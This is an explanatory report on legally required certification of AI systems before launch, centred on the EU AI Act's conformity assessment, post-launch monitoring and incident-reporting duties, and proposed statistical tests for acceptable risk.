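# Legally required certification before an AI system is launched

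## What a legal launch gate is and how it differs from a company's own testing

A launch gate is a condition that an AI system must meet before its developer may release it. Many companies set their own launch gates, and some laws set them too. The EU AI Act, US medical device law, US state rules on driverless cars and China's rules on generative AI services all forbid developers to release certain systems until they have shown that the systems meet requirements the developers did not set. The proof is usually a certificate, which is a formal statement by the developer, an outside assessor or a state body that the system meets the requirements.

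The tests for a legal certificate are often ones the company would have run anyway, but the law changes who decides what counts as passing and what happens if the company launches without passing.

### A company's own gate

Offline testing means a company's own tests of a system on stored or simulated data before real users meet it. For a product built on a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, the company typically runs each new version through a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers, often with a second language model as judge. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) explains that such tests catch the failures a company already knows to look for, while measurements on live users catch the ones it did not foresee. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends releasing in stages, with offline tests first, then stress tests in simulation, then a limited live release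 that the company can quickly reverse. In the limited release that *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes, the new system might handle ten percent of live traffic while the old one handles the rest.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a stricter internal gate for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks such as screening a bank's new customers. Software generates test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules. The agent works through them, a language model marks each one as a pass or a fail, and the share of passes decides the outcome:

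- at 0.95 or above, the company may deploy the agent;
- from 0.80 up to 0.95, an authorised person must review it first;
- below 0.80, the gate blocks it.

A signed "Trust Certificate" ties the result to one version of the code, the model and the rule description, and a change to any of them voids the certificate.

An agent that scores 0.93 goes to the human reviewer, who has good reason not to rely on the score. Tuan and Sanyal call the two thresholds "illustrative" and have not calibrated them against real incidents. No agent in their pilot reached 0.95, and the deployment gate is still a proposed design. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform. The score is imprecise because each test suite in the pilot had only 30 scenarios, so 0.93 means 28 passes. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.79 to 0.98, so chance alone could move the same agent up to approval or, just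 barely, down to a block.

The pass rate also depends on which rules the scenarios cover, so an agent could pass nearly every test and still break a rule that no scenario covers. Tuan and Sanyal checked their test suites against 125 requirements from statutes and regulations in the United States and Vietnam. Their own method covered 48.3% of them on average, about half of the 95% minimum they set for a valid certificate.

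An average also doesn't show whether a failure was trivial or grave. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that ran alongside the real screening process without affecting it. The agent handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for romanising Vietnamese names had dropped the accents. If that means it got 27 out of 29 right, it scored 0.93.

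There is a further question about whether any offline score predicts what will happen to users. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone*, a paper from the streaming company Spotify, treats this as a problem of estimation. Let *X* be the gain in offline score from a change to the system, and *τ* the true effect of that change on users. A company can release the change on offline evidence alone only if

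P(*τ* ≤ 0 | *X*) ≤ *α*,

that is, if the probability that the change does users no good, given the offline result, stays within a limit *α* that the company has chosen. The company cannot get this probability from the offline tests themselves. It has to estimate it from comparable past changes for which it measured both the offline gain and the effect in an A/B test, an experiment that gives different versions to two groups of live users.

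Schultzberg applied the method to 183 cases from the Upworthy Research Archive, a public collection of headline experiments by a news site. The offline scores predicted the live results so weakly that the rule required a live test for all 183 changes. This result may not apply to banking agents, which are very different from headlines. But the 0.95 threshold still needs a similar record of offline scores and live results, and nobody has compiled one yet.

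### The same score under a legal gate

In *Self Declaration and Attestation* (2021), Warren Merkel of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reduces the assessment of any product to four questions: how should it perform, how do we know that it does, who says so, and what assurance is there that it still will next week? A company with an internal gate answers all four itself. Under a legal gate, someone outside the company answers at least the first, and usually some of the others.

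| | Internal gate (Tuan and Sanyal) | Legal gate |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the bar? | The company or its software vendor | A legislature, regulator or standards body |
| What follows from 0.93? | Review by an authorised person | It depends on the legal requirements, which may not include a pass rate |
| Who sees the result? | The company | An outside assessor or authority; under self-declaration, perhaps only an authority that asks |
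| May management override it? | Yes, by changing the threshold | No |
| What does launching anyway cost? | Nothing in itself, though the company may be liable for harm | Penalties or a forced withdrawal, even if no harm follows |
| What duties continue? | Those the company has set itself, here a new certificate after any change | Those in the law, often monitoring, incident reports and reassessment after major changes |

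Tuan and Sanyal want the gate to sit in the infrastructure, where application code cannot bypass it. That would stop an engineer in a hurry but not an executive who orders the threshold lowered to 0.90, since the company owns the infrastructure and wrote the rule. An executive can ignore a legal gate too, but then the launch is unlawful. The size of the penalty depends on the statute. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give 7% as the upper limit of fines under the EU AI Act. This is a share of worldwide annual turnover and applies to the most serious breaches, so a company that only skipped an assessment should not expect to face that rate.

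Unlike ordinary liability, a launch gate applies before anything has gone wrong. Under Vietnam's anti-money-laundering law, according to Tuan and Sanyal, the bank is liable for a missed sanctions match, not the software vendor. That gives the bank a reason to test carefully, but it does not stop the bank from launching. Tuan and Sanyal report that Vietnam has now added a launch gate through its 2025 AI law, which classes AI in banking and insurance as high-risk and requires compliance by September 2027. They expect their certificates to serve as evidence under that law. The vendor will then no longer decide whether 0.93 or 0.95 is good enough.

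A legal launch gate needs a standard set outside the company, and there are few existing standards to draw on for AI agents. Aircraft software, medical software and cars have long-standing technical standards for checks before release, but Tuan and Sanyal find no equivalent for agents in regulated businesses. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that release criteria should become stricter with an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its field and the range of things it can do. It also describes testing and deployment as a stage with fewer established technical practices than the rest of an agent's lifecycle. A legislature can therefore require certification before anyone has agreed on what evidence should count.

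Schultzberg points out that once a company uses an internal gate to release changes on offline evidence alone, it stops measuring their live effects, so it can no longer tell whether the offline score still predicts them. Schultzberg proposes still sending a random share of the approved changes to a live test. A legal gate has the same weakness if the authority assesses a system only once. Legal duties to monitor the system and report incidents after launch matter because they supply some of the missing evidence, though incident reports cover only the failures that someone noticed.

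### Four kinds of legal gate

NIST lists four parties that can assess whether a product meets its requirements: the supplier, the purchaser, an independent body and the government. Legal launch gates mostly rely on the supplier, an independent body or the government. Some laws only require the developer to file information with an authority.

The lightest form of assessment is the developer's own declaration. The developer tests the system, signs a statement that it meets the legal requirements and is legally liable if the statement is false. The EU AI Act allows this for most of the systems it classes as high-risk. Offline testing has a direct legal role here, because a supplier's declaration is based on the company's own testing, according to the American National Standards Institute's guide *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*. The agent that scored 0.93 might go through the same tests,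 but its developer would have to match the results to a list of requirements that someone else wrote and sign the claim. The weakness is that nobody outside the company has to look at the evidence before launch.

Certification by an outside assessor partly closes that gap. In the EU these assessors are "notified bodies", independent organisations that a member state has designated for the work. *AI Assessment in Practice* describes a voluntary Swiss scheme that shows how such an assessment can work, developed by Forster, Schilling and colleagues with the certification company CertX. The applicant first assesses how risky its own system is, and the certifier checks that assessment. The certifier then works through a list of objectives, each with accepted ways of meeting it. One objective is that the applicant define performance metrics, state the performance it expects and justify its choice.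 Under this scheme, the developer of the 0.93 agent would therefore still propose the standard for its own system, and the certifier would judge whether the justification holds. Anyone relying on a certificate also needs to know which objectives the assessor checked, because coverage can be uneven. At the time of the paper, the Swiss scheme had 62 objectives on human oversight and two on safety, and those on fairness were still to come.

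Under state approval, a public authority decides whether a system can launch, and the developer must wait for that decision. The US Food and Drug Administration clears medical AI this way, and some US states issue permits for driverless cars. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, describes mandatory certification before release as a form of licensing. Some who commented to the agency, including OpenAI, wanted it for the most capable models. Others warned that it would protect large incumbents from start-ups, or that it would delay even error fixes in products already in use. The agency thought requiring certification for every AI system was impractical. Delay is a serious concern for software that changes weekly, so some regulators now approve certain future changes in advance.

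Compulsory filing requires the developer to submit information about the system to an authority. China has required this since March 2022 for recommendation algorithms that can sway public opinion, as Darapaneni and colleagues report. If the authority merely records what it receives, it learns about the system but has little control over the launch. If it can refuse the filing, and the developer may not launch until the filing is accepted, the requirement works as an approval process, so the label in the statute is a poor guide to how strict a gate is.

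### Voluntary certificates and management systems

A voluntary certificate can rely on the same tests and outside assessor as a compulsory one, but a company may launch without it. If the agent that scored 0.93 fails a voluntary assessment, its developer can fix it, try a more lenient certifier or release it uncertified. According to NTIA, a rigorous and independent voluntary certificate helps buyers compare products and gives developers a reason to compete on trustworthiness. That incentive may be strong where large customers insist on a certificate, but weak where the people at risk are not the buyers.

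Many of the certificates that AI companies advertise apply to the company rather than to a product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to handle AI risks. Certification is voluntary, and a certificate typically lasts three years with annual audits, according to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026).

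If a company's written procedure is to test every agent, record the score and have someone review any score below 0.95, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can check that the procedure exists and that staff follow it. The auditor does not have to find out whether the agent misses names on a sanctions list. *CEDAR-42001* (2026) states that the standard does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. Management-system certificates in older industries have the same limit. In their joint guidance on the food safety standard ISO 22000, IAF and ISO, the international bodies for accreditation and standards, warn that a certificate does not mean that the products are certified, that the company will never have to recall them, or that anyone has verified full compliance with the law.

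*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) distinguishes between evaluation, compliance and governance. Evaluation measures how an agent behaves under test, and 0.93 is an evaluation result. Compliance concerns whether the agent and its use meet legal and other obligations, which is what a legal gate checks. Governance concerns whether the organisation has the approvals, monitoring and accountability to run the agent responsibly, and ISO/IEC 42001 falls into this category. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another.

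The certificate still has some legal use. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that it can serve as evidence of due care in a negligence suit, and that much of the work of getting it will count towards the quality management that the EU AI Act requires. But the Act presumes compliance only for those who follow a "harmonised" standard, a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, and ISO/IEC 42001 is not one. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the Act.

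### Safety cases

Some gates require a safety case instead of a score or a checklist. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the bank's agent, the main claim might be that it is safe enough to screen new customers if a person checks every near match. Narrower claims would support that one: that the agent recognises names in every spelling the bank receives, that staff catch the matches it misses, and that the bank can switch it off within minutes. Each claim needs its own evidence, and the 0.93 would support only one or two of them.

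This makes the weak points easier to find, because a critic can attack a particular claim or ask why one follows from another. It also ties the conclusion to a specific use, so a case for using a system to screen customers would not cover using it to approve loans. But the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and readers can miss a bad assumption in a persuasive document, so the value of a safety case depends largely on how closely it is scrutinized. A developer can attach a safety case to its own declaration or submit it to an outside assessor or a state body.

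### How many countries require assessment before use

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the broadest recent survey, examined 24 countries as of August 31, 2026. It comes from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. One of its 130 detailed indicators, number 3.3.1, records whether the law requires specified AI systems to undergo third-party assessment, certification or a safety assessment by an authority before use. But the survey publishes results only for 22 broader indicators, so it does not show how many countries have such a requirement.

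The broader indicator that contains it covers independent verification and continuing review, and more than 40% of the 24 countries reached its top two tiers. That figure is not the share with a legal launch gate, because a country can reach the second tier with a voluntary certification scheme if it also supervises systems after launch or publishes its findings. Indicator 3.3.1 is too narrow in one respect, because it leaves out gates that rest on the developer's own declaration.

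A separate indicator, on control over deployment, is more informative about enforcement. To reach its top two tiers, a country needed, among other things, an authority that had suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. About a fifth of the countries reached those tiers.

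## The EU AI Act before launch: what the provider of a high-risk system must show

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to show that they meet its requirements before launch, but this obligation does not yet apply. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and most providers of high-risk systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) took effect and postponed the obligation to 2 December 2027 for most uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

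From then on, a provider must show that its AI system meets a set of legal requirements before launching it, through a procedure called a conformity assessment in EU law. The provider is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. For most of the uses on the Act's own list, the provider will carry out the assessment alone.

### How a system becomes high-risk

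Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk in two ways, one of which depends on product safety law. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law also requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. Software that looks for cancer in X-rays will normally meet both conditions.

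AI systems can also be high-risk because of what people use them for, whether or not they are part of a physical product. Annex III lists these uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the justice system and elections.

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or improves work a person has already finished. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The provider decides whether its own system is exempt, and one that wrongly claims the exemption skips every requirement described below. A provider claiming the exemption must therefore document its reasoning before launch and register the system in an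 EU database. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission proposed abolishing this registration and that civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities objected. The final law keeps the registration but no longer requires the entry to summarize the provider's reasons, though authorities can still request the full assessment.

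The 2026 amendments also narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety do not have one. The change may be smaller than it looks, because any component whose failure would endanger health and safety is still a safety component. For example, software that tunes a gas boiler to save fuel is a safety component if a fault could release carbon monoxide into the house, but not if a fault would only waste gas.

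The amendments made a larger change for machinery, moving it from Section A of Annex I to Section B, which also contains cars and aircraft. The AI Act's requirements reach Section B products only through changes to the law of each sector. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to Niestadt, business groups had asked for this approach in all sectors that already have product safety laws.

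### What the provider must show

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 sets one for its provider. For a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, these articles require the following.

| Article | Subject | What the provider of the CV tool must do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Work out how the tool could harm applicants, including through foreseeable misuse, reduce those risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
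| 10 | Data | Use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and examine them for bias |
| 11 | Technical file | Document the system before launch and keep the documents up to date |
| 12 | Logging | Build the tool so that it records events automatically |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Give employers instructions that state the tool's accuracy, limits and known risks |
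| 14 | Human oversight | Make it possible for a recruiter to understand, override or stop the tool |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an "appropriate" level of each |
| 17 | Quality management | Maintain written procedures for design, testing, data, monitoring and incident reports, and say who is responsible for what |

The requirements are general. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, but the Act does not set the thresholds. The provider of the CV tool has to decide how often the tool may reject a well-qualified applicant, and justify that decision.

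A provider cannot easily test whether its tool treats ethnic groups differently without knowing who belongs to which group. EU data protection law generally restricts the use of data on ethnicity. A new Article 4a lets providers use such data to find and correct bias, but only where synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough, and they must delete it afterwards.

All this evidence goes into the technical file. Annex IV lists its contents, including the system's intended purpose and design, the origin of its training data, the test methods and results, the measures for human oversight and the risk management process. The provider must also explain why the chosen performance metrics suit the system, list the standards it followed and include a plan for monitoring after launch. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form.

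### Who judges the evidence

Article 43 assigns each kind of system a procedure. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, mapped these procedures across the Act and the product laws it refers to. With the 2026 amendments, the main routes are these:

| System | Procedure | Who judges it before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | Internal control | The provider |
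| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own "common specifications" | Internal control or assessment by a notified body, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| Other biometrics | Assessment by a notified body | A notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added | Usually a notified body, but sometimes the manufacturer |
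| Products in Section B of Annex I | Whatever the product's own law requires | Depends on that law |

The internal control procedure in Annex VI has three steps. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then examines its technical file to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it checks that the development process and monitoring plans match the file.

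Under Annex VII, an outside notified body audits the provider's quality management, studies the technical file and has access to the training and test data. If the provider's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it runs its own. It also audits the provider periodically after launch.

Under Article 43, the Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other Annex III uses without a new law, taking into account how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

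### Standards and notified bodies

Following a harmonised standard creates a presumption of compliance only for the requirements the standard covers. The European standards organisations write these standards at the Commission's request. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that it reviews each finished standard and cites it in the Official Journal only if the review is positive.

The first standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC, which wrote the standard, present it in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* as a way to comply with Article 17. The Official Journal has since cited it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October 2026.

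EN 18286 therefore has a legal force that ISO/IEC 42001, the voluntary management standard, lacks. But both standards are about the organisation, so a company that follows EN 18286 can presume that its procedures comply, but not that its data, accuracy or arrangements for human oversight do. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as one of the first building blocks, with other standards to cover risk management, cybersecurity and logging.

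The missing standards matter most for biometrics. Providers of biometric systems may assess themselves only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and EN 18286 does not cover them. Unless the other standards are ready in time, every new biometric system will have to be assessed by a notified body from December 2027.

It is uncertain whether there will be enough notified bodies. In March 2026, a briefing by Niestadt listed delays in designating assessment bodies among the main obstacles to applying the Act, but neither the briefing nor the amending regulation gives a count of notified bodies under the Act. The EU has a temporary solution for regulated products. Bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts, for instance, may also assess the AI in them if they have passed certain checks, but they must apply for designation under the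 AI Act by 28 January 2028. This does not help with biometrics, which had no earlier product law and so has no existing notified bodies.

### The declaration, the CE mark and the fines

After a successful assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity under Article 47 and must keep it for ten years in case an authority asks for it. Under Article 48, the provider adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the mark. Article 49 requires the provider of an Annex III system to register in the EU database before launch. Most entries are public, but those for policing and migration are not. Providers of critical infrastructure systems register nationally instead.

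To a buyer, a CE mark from internal control looks much like one from a notified body, except that the latter carries the body's identification number. Jacobs and colleagues warn providers that the mark does not protect them from product liability, so a court may still find a certified system defective.

The fine for skipping the assessment, the declaration or the registration can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extend this to "small mid-caps", firms slightly too big to count as medium-sized. The maximum fine for a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore fell from €15 million to €3 million. Misleading an authority or a notified body carries a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

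National authorities enforce most of these rules. The exception most relevant to AI companies is that the Commission's AI Office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own or its group's general-purpose model. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate.

### Two systems from design to launch

Suppose a company develops the CV-ranking tool and wants to launch it in January 2028. Recruitment is on the Annex III list, and ranking people by their work history is profiling, so the company cannot claim the exemption. A tool that only converted CVs into a common format might be able to. The company tests the tool, finds that it ranks applicants with career breaks too low, corrects this and records both results in the technical file. It writes instructions telling employers what the tool can't assess, and builds a screen where recruiters can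 see and change the ranking.

The provider then checks its own work under Annex VI, signs the declaration, adds a digital CE mark and registers the tool. It can start selling the next day, though no one outside the company has read the file. An authority may ask for the file later, perhaps after a complaint, and the company will then have to defend the thresholds it chose. How well this self-check works depends on how likely the company thinks such a request is.

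Suppose another company sells cameras that compare football spectators' faces with a list of banned fans. This is remote biometric identification, which is also on the Annex III list. Unlocking a phone with one's own face is not on the list, because it only confirms that a person is who they claim to be. Complying with the AI Act would not make the cameras lawful in every stadium, since data protection law applies separately.

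Much of the preparation is the same, but Article 14 also requires that, with few exceptions, at least two people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Without harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15, the company must also apply to a notified body and declare that it has not made the same application to another one. The notified body audits the company, reads the file and examines the data. If it finds that the training data do not meet the requirements, the company must retrain the system before applying again. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate valid for up to four years, and the company can sign the declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and register the system. If the buyer were a police force, a public authority would take the notified body's place.

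The Act still sets no limit on false alarms for the notified body to apply. If the system wrongly flags one face in a thousand, a crowd of 40,000 will produce about 40 false alarms per match. The notified body can, however, ask whether the company measured the error rate properly and whether the stewards can cope with 40 alarms.

### Why the dates moved

The official reason for the delay is that companies would have had to comply before they knew how. According to the European Union's amending regulation, standards, guidance and national authorities were late, which would have raised compliance costs without good reason. The Commission first proposed that the date depend on when standards became available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest possible dates. Parliament and the Council made those dates fixed. Companies now know when they must comply, but the requirements will apply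 on those dates even if the standards are late again.

Niestadt reports that the Commission expected the new timetable to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, and that it did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. Consumer groups objected to the delay. Their objection has some force, because the delay also increases the number of systems that never have to meet the pre-launch requirements.

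Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, not just the copies already sold. If the CV company sells its first copy in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it can keep selling the same version for years without any assessment. This gives the company a reason to launch early and then avoid improvements that would significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

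### A trial of self-assessment

The Act relies heavily on providers to assess their own systems. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* describes one attempt at this by three researchers in Graz. They rebuilt the emotion recognition model from an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's facial expression. They then assessed the model with a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. This detailed questionnaire covers six dimensions of trustworthiness, but the team had time for only two, reliability and fairness.

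The rebuilt original model chose the right one of four emotions 53.88% of the time. Closer testing showed that its confidence in its answers was only about 27%, a problem the accuracy figure had hidden. Dividing confidence evenly among the four emotions would give 25%. The training data also did not record age, sex or ethnicity, so nobody could have checked the model for fairness.

The team built a larger model, added data and used software to label the faces by demographic group. Accuracy rose to 68.19%, above a minimum target of 60%, and confidence rose to 78.7%. Accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between women and men and by up to 7.85 points between ethnic groups. The team concluded that the new model met the catalogue's criteria on both dimensions.

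The questionnaire clearly led the team to faults that they then fixed, which is a good argument for structured self-assessment. But the team also had a lot of discretion. The new model was right for only 45.61% of people aged 70 or over, and the team accepted this because older people were not the installation's main audience. They counted the rise in confidence as a gain in reliability, although a model that is 78.7% confident and 68.19% accurate is probably overconfident. The old and new models also had different test data, so their accuracies are not directly comparable.

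Legally, the exercise falls well short of a conformity assessment. The Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, and the team did not set up the quality management system or post-launch monitoring that the Act requires. Emotion recognition counts as biometrics under Annex III, so without harmonised standards for Articles 9 to 15, a provider could not certify such a system itself. It also could not sell one for use in workplaces or schools, where the Act has banned emotion recognition since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

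### Borrowed procedures for regulated products

For products in Section A of Annex I, the EU added the AI requirements to existing assessments so that manufacturers would not need two. This aim goes back to a 2020 Commission white paper. With separate assessments, a company that makes AI-controlled lifts would have to satisfy one assessor that the lift is safe and another that its software is safe.

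Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, argue that the drawbacks of this convenience outweigh its benefits. They object partly to how the Act determines which systems are high-risk. It relies on each product law to determine which products need an outside assessor, but legislators mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind. If adding AI makes a previously harmless product dangerous, the product law may still not require an outside assessment, and then the AI is not high-risk either. According to the AI Act's own recitals, product laws do not deal with risks specific to AI.

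Their clearest example is custom-made medical devices. EU law does not require an outside assessment for most of these, even in the highest risk class. Custom-made software that informs life-or-death treatment decisions can therefore fall entirely outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Jacobs and colleagues suspect that the legislators did not intend this gap, but the 2026 amendments did not close it.

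They also object to the procedures. Some product laws let an assessor examine one specimen and leave the manufacturer to ensure that the rest match it. That works for a pressure valve, but less well for a system that keeps learning or whose behaviour nobody can fully predict from an inspection, because much then depends on how the company notices and handles problems later. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that an assessment should cover both the system and the company's quality management, and that the assessor should keep checking after launch.

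The original Act added checks of the technical file to the product procedures, but no audit of quality management. The Commission's 2025 draft would have added the audit and removed the file checks, which Jacobs and colleagues warned would replace one gap with another. The final text of Article 43 largely addresses this concern by requiring both, along with continued surveillance of the quality management system.

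Their remaining criticism is mostly about scope, and the aim of avoiding double assessment is a weaker defence against it. If no outsider assesses a custom-made device, there is no double assessment to avoid. The EU's approach is easier to defend where a product already has a competent assessor, who can judge how the software and hardware interact. The accreditation body has an institutional interest in more outside assessment because it accredits the assessors, but readers can verify the gap for custom-made devices in the text of the law.

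### A proposal to put a number on acceptable risk

Whichever route a system takes, Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be acceptable and lets the provider judge whether it is. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes taking that judgement away from the provider. A public authority would set a maximum failure probability, *δ*, and the range of disturbances, *ε*, that the system must withstand, such as glare or a scratched lens for a car's camera. A statistical test would then determine whether the system's failure probability stays within the limit.

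The test, called RoMA, needs no access to the inside of the model. It takes an input that the system classifies correctly, say a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly disturbed copies within *ε*. For each copy it records the highest confidence that the system gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, or can be converted to one, then their mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* are enough to estimate how often a wrong answer would exceed a critical level *t*:

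P(failure) = 1 − Φ((*t* − *μ*) / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the average plus the margin is no higher than *δ*.

The assessor of the football cameras would then have a published limit and a repeatable test, and a critic who doubted the certificate could run the test again. The people who decided how much risk the public should bear would also have to do so openly.

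The evidence for the method is encouraging but limited. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. In a test on language models with random typing errors, the estimates were 94.44% and 93.94%, against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. However, the scores in such tests often do not follow a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee then does not hold, even if the estimate is accurate. Levy and Perl also work through an automatic braking example, but only to illustrate the procedure, and they report no measured results for it.

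For that system they borrow aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. An agreement to within 1% says little about failures that rare. The margin for sampling error is also a serious problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the number of inputs *n* needed for a margin *m* at confidence level 1 − *α* is at least

*n* = ln(1/*α*) / (2*m*²).

At 99% confidence, a margin of one percentage point takes about 23,000 inputs, which is feasible. A margin of one in a billion takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs, which would take some 73,000 years to test at a million per second. The aviation limit is also a rate per hour, while the test measures failures per input, so a regulator would have to convert between them. The method looks usable for limits of around 1%, which might suit the football cameras, but not for the braking system that Levy and Perl chose.

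The test also misses several kinds of failure. Because it starts from inputs the system gets right, it does not count the pedestrians the system misses in perfect conditions. It covers random disturbances within *ε*, not deliberate attacks or situations nobody foresaw, and random sampling can miss a small region of inputs where the system fails badly. Levy and Perl acknowledge these last limits and say that fairness needs separate rules. Fairness is most of the problem for the CV tool. A tool that marked women down every time, however they formatted their CVs, would be very stable under small disturbances and could pass with an excellent score.

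## The EU AI Act after launch: monitoring, incident reports and changes to the system

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must keep checking it for as long as people use it, report serious incidents, and repeat the conformity assessment if the system changes substantially.

So far these duties apply to almost no systems. The articles on monitoring and incident reports formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market by then are exempt from monitoring and incident reports as well as the assessment, so a provider that launches before the rules apply has no duty under the Act to look for problems afterwards.

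### Monitoring the system in use

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and to use them to check that the system still meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15. The data come from deployers and other useful sources, such as complaints. Where relevant, the provider must also study how its system interacts with other AI systems. The provider sets all this out in the monitoring plan in its technical file. Article 9 requires the provider to use the findings in its risk management.

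A company that sells a credit-scoring model to banks is the provider of a high-risk system, because scoring people's creditworthiness is on the Annex III list. Each bank is a deployer. The company might collect default rates among borrowers, approval rates by age and sex, and complaints from applicants.

Default rates cover only approved applicants, so if the model wrongly rejects 500 reliable people, the repayment data won't show the mistake. A good plan would also check rejections, for example by manually reviewing a random sample, but the Act leaves that choice to the provider.

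The Commission was supposed to prescribe a binding template for the plan by February 2026. The European Union's amending regulation replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit the plan to their own organisation. This flexibility is useful because a credit model and a surgical robot need different data, but authorities will find it harder to compare plans that follow no common format. Providers of Annex III systems will also have only three months between the guidance deadline and the date they must comply.

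### What the deployer must do

The bank sees what happens to individual applicants, but the company rarely does. Article 26 therefore requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to pass on relevant information. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Banks must keep these logs as part of their records under financial services law. Six months would be too short for credit scoring, because many borrowers default later than that.

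If a bank has reason to believe that the model could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform both the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. This applies even if no one has been harmed yet. But suspension means going back to an older model or to manual decisions, so a bank has some reason not to look closely for such risks.

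### A serious incident, step by step

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Suppose a bank employee notices in 2029 that the credit model rejects nearly everyone with a surname typical of one region. The bank must immediately tell the provider and then the authority. The provider has to work out whether this is a serious incident and whether the model caused it.

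The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) is the main source of help with both questions. Under the draft, the model is a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if a person made the final decision. One of the draft's examples of indirect harm is a bank refusing a loan because of a wrong score.

A single wrongful refusal would still not be reportable, because according to the draft a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes with them significantly and "on a large scale". The surname pattern would qualify, since the draft gives almost the same example. The Act contains no such condition for rights. The European Commission infers it from the word "serious" in "serious incident", and argues that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action. The worry about volume is reasonable, but the draft sets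 no threshold for "large scale". Discrimination is also hard to see in a single case, so someone has to compare many decisions to find out whether there is anything to report.

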